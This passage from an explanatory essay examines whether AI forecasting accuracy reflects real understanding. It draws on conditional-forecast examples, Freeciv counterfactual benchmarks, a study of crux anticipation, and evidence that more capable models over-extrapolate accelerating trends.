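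The figures below are invented to show how large the gap can be. The winner has no effect on the economy in this example.

| Economy before the election | Chance | Democrats' chance of winning | Chance of a bad economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The probability of a bad economy if the Democrats win is

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.32 / 0.60,

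or 53%. If they lose, it is 0.13 / 0.40, or 32.5%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who took the difference for the effect of a Democratic victory would be badly misled.

The experts Alexander spoke to suggested adding further conditions, such as the state of the economy before the vote. In the example, this would show that the winner makes no difference. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI system. The method still depends on choosing the right conditions, which requires some idea of what causes what.

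According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp what a conditional was. He gives no figures. In November 2026, the experts thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and were working on a better measurement.

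Conditional forecasts are already in use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four leading models put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.47%. When each model assumed faster progress in AI capabilities than it expected, the group's estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. Nobody can check that factor soon, and it doesn't measure how much risk the faster progress itself would cause.

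### Replaying a simulated world

In the real world, researchers can observe what happened after an event, but not what would have happened without it. The institute therefore used Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilisations establish cities, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play it again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave models a report on turn 60 and asked about later turns, up to turn 270. In some cases, the researchers changed a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury.

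All nine models in this pilot forecast the changed games better when they knew about the change, but their forecasts could still be poor. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 after the change of government, which is much worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues describe these runs as demonstrations rather than a full test.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with eleven models and 475 game worlds. For each change to a game, they compared the effect d that a model predicted with the actual effect D:

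score = 1 − (sum of |d − D|) / (sum of |D|).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change raises a treasury by 100 and the model predicts a rise of 250, the score is −0.5. Random variation between replays limited the best achievable score to about 0.39.

Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, so they would have done better by predicting that nothing would change. Most predicted the direction of effects better than chance but got the size wrong. They also adjusted their forecasts about as much after irrelevant changes as after real ones. The models struggled partly because they were unfamiliar with the rules, some of which Li and colleagues had modified. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 with a manual and other tools.

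Models that made good ordinary forecasts didn't consistently predict effects well or correctly infer the civilisations' hidden traits. This is the clearest evidence that forecasting accuracy can fail to measure something important, although a game with fixed rules may be a poor guide to how models reason about real economies.

### Knowing what a forecast depends on

People who understand why they expect an event can usually name the facts that would change their minds. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They define a crux as a smaller question that a model answers differently across repeated forecasts of the same event, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

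The researchers collected about 30 live forecasts for each of 15 Metaculus events and nine for each of 59 college basketball games. A model compared the forecasts in pairs and listed the cruxes, meaning the facts on which they differed. Separately, a model had predicted the cruxes without seeing any forecasts. The predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than they did after the researchers shuffled the two lists at random.

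For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model predicted that one crux would be whether free throws decided the game. The forecasts instead differed over matters such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. For the basketball games, the same model wrote the forecasts and predicted the cruxes from the same scouting reports, so missing information can't explain the mismatch.

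The result may reflect a difference in style more than a lack of understanding. The expected cruxes tended to be broad questions about the future, while the real ones were often details about the past, so a matching program would seldom pair them. The definition of a crux also leaves out important facts that all the forecasts agree on. If every forecast assumed that an airline had enough cash, the airline's cash wouldn't be a crux, even if its survival depended on it. The study does show that asking a model beforehand what its forecast will depend on is an unreliable way to find out where its answers vary.

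CruxBench, a related benchmark described by Reber and colleagues, avoids the problem of matching phrases. Each model names a question and is scored by how far the answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picks the time of the answer at random.

### Knowledge that doesn't affect the forecast

Models can also know a relevant fact and fail to use it. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, studied forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them. Models received the rising phase of simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers and forecast a range of later values. More capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth was linear before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61.

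The more capable models recognised the accelerating growth and extended it, so the top of their forecast range was far too high once the growth stopped. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. When asked directly, models identified the inflationary crises in 46 of 48 cases. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a central forecast about seven million times too high.

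Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure. In the Freeciv games, more capable models had better Brier scores but worse long-range forecasts of the underlying quantities. If the question is whether a treasury will exceed 500, a forecaster who expects a billion gets the same score as one who expects 600, as long as both state the same probability. Knowledge may sometimes help, since naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak reversed the pattern, although the models may have remembered how those outbreaks went.

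### Forecasts of AI progress

Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI capabilities every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November.

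A 5% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. But it doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Among 20 independent forecasts of 5%, the probability that at least one event happens is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

If 100 events are each given a 5% chance and every forecast is sound, about five should happen, and anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. Someone who looks for a striking failure afterwards will therefore often find one. The proof does favour people who gave it a higher probability, because it was ten times as likely if the true chance was 50% as if it was 5%, but one outcome can't establish which probability was right.

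Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, and Alexander links to a long list of them. These errors are not independent, though, because forecasters who underestimate the general pace of AI research will underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and many other subjects. Alexander also reports that some experts see no special problem with forecasts of AI.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people predicted AI capabilities successfully largely by the simple method of extending trend lines, even when the results sounded like science fiction. One example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. He correctly expected chatbots, models that write out their reasoning and AI agents, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed.

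Extending the trend thus worked well for forecasting AI capabilities but very badly for Brazilian prices. A forecaster who understood both subjects would have some reason to expect growth to continue in the first case and stop in the second. A few successes with either kind of trend aren't enough to distinguish that forecaster from one who always extends the trend.

### The case for accuracy as understanding

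Robert de Neufville, the forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks AI systems have passed this point. He had doubted that language models could produce new insights, but changed his mind as they began to solve open problems in mathematics. He now says that forecasting agents "are able to reason through forecasting questions like a skilled human forecaster".

The best argument for his view is the breadth of the models' success. Extending trends works for some questions and answering No works for others, but no single shallow rule does well on car sales, elections, court cases and wars. Picking the right rule for each question requires a good deal of knowledge about how those subjects differ. Forecasting also seems related to the abilities tested in the game, which included hidden traits and the effects of changes. Li and colleagues found that models' overall scores in the game correlated more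 closely with real-world forecasting leaderboards than with an index of general capability.

People fail many of the same tests. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants judged it more likely that a woman was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which breaks the consequence rule. In Lee and colleagues' pilot, the combined forecasts of ten people were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible ranges. Experts can also misjudge their own field. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls once thinking that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. Failures like these can't show that language models lack understanding unless they also show that people lack it.

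The comparison works less well for the size of the errors. A person who gives inconsistent answers can often notice the conflict and settle on one view that they still hold the next day. Filbry and colleagues found that a model can resolve a conflict within a chat, but the next chat starts without the result unless the model's developers add some form of memory.

One can also reject the distinction between understanding and success. On this view, understanding interest rates just means answering many kinds of questions about them correctly, and there is no further fact about whether the answers come from real understanding. Whether a model understands then depends on the range of questions it can answer. The network that predicted orbits failed by this standard too, because it predicted positions correctly but not forces. A language model that forecasts central bank decisions would likewise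 have to predict how a different decision would affect the economy. Tournaments don't test this because they score forecasts only against what actually happens.
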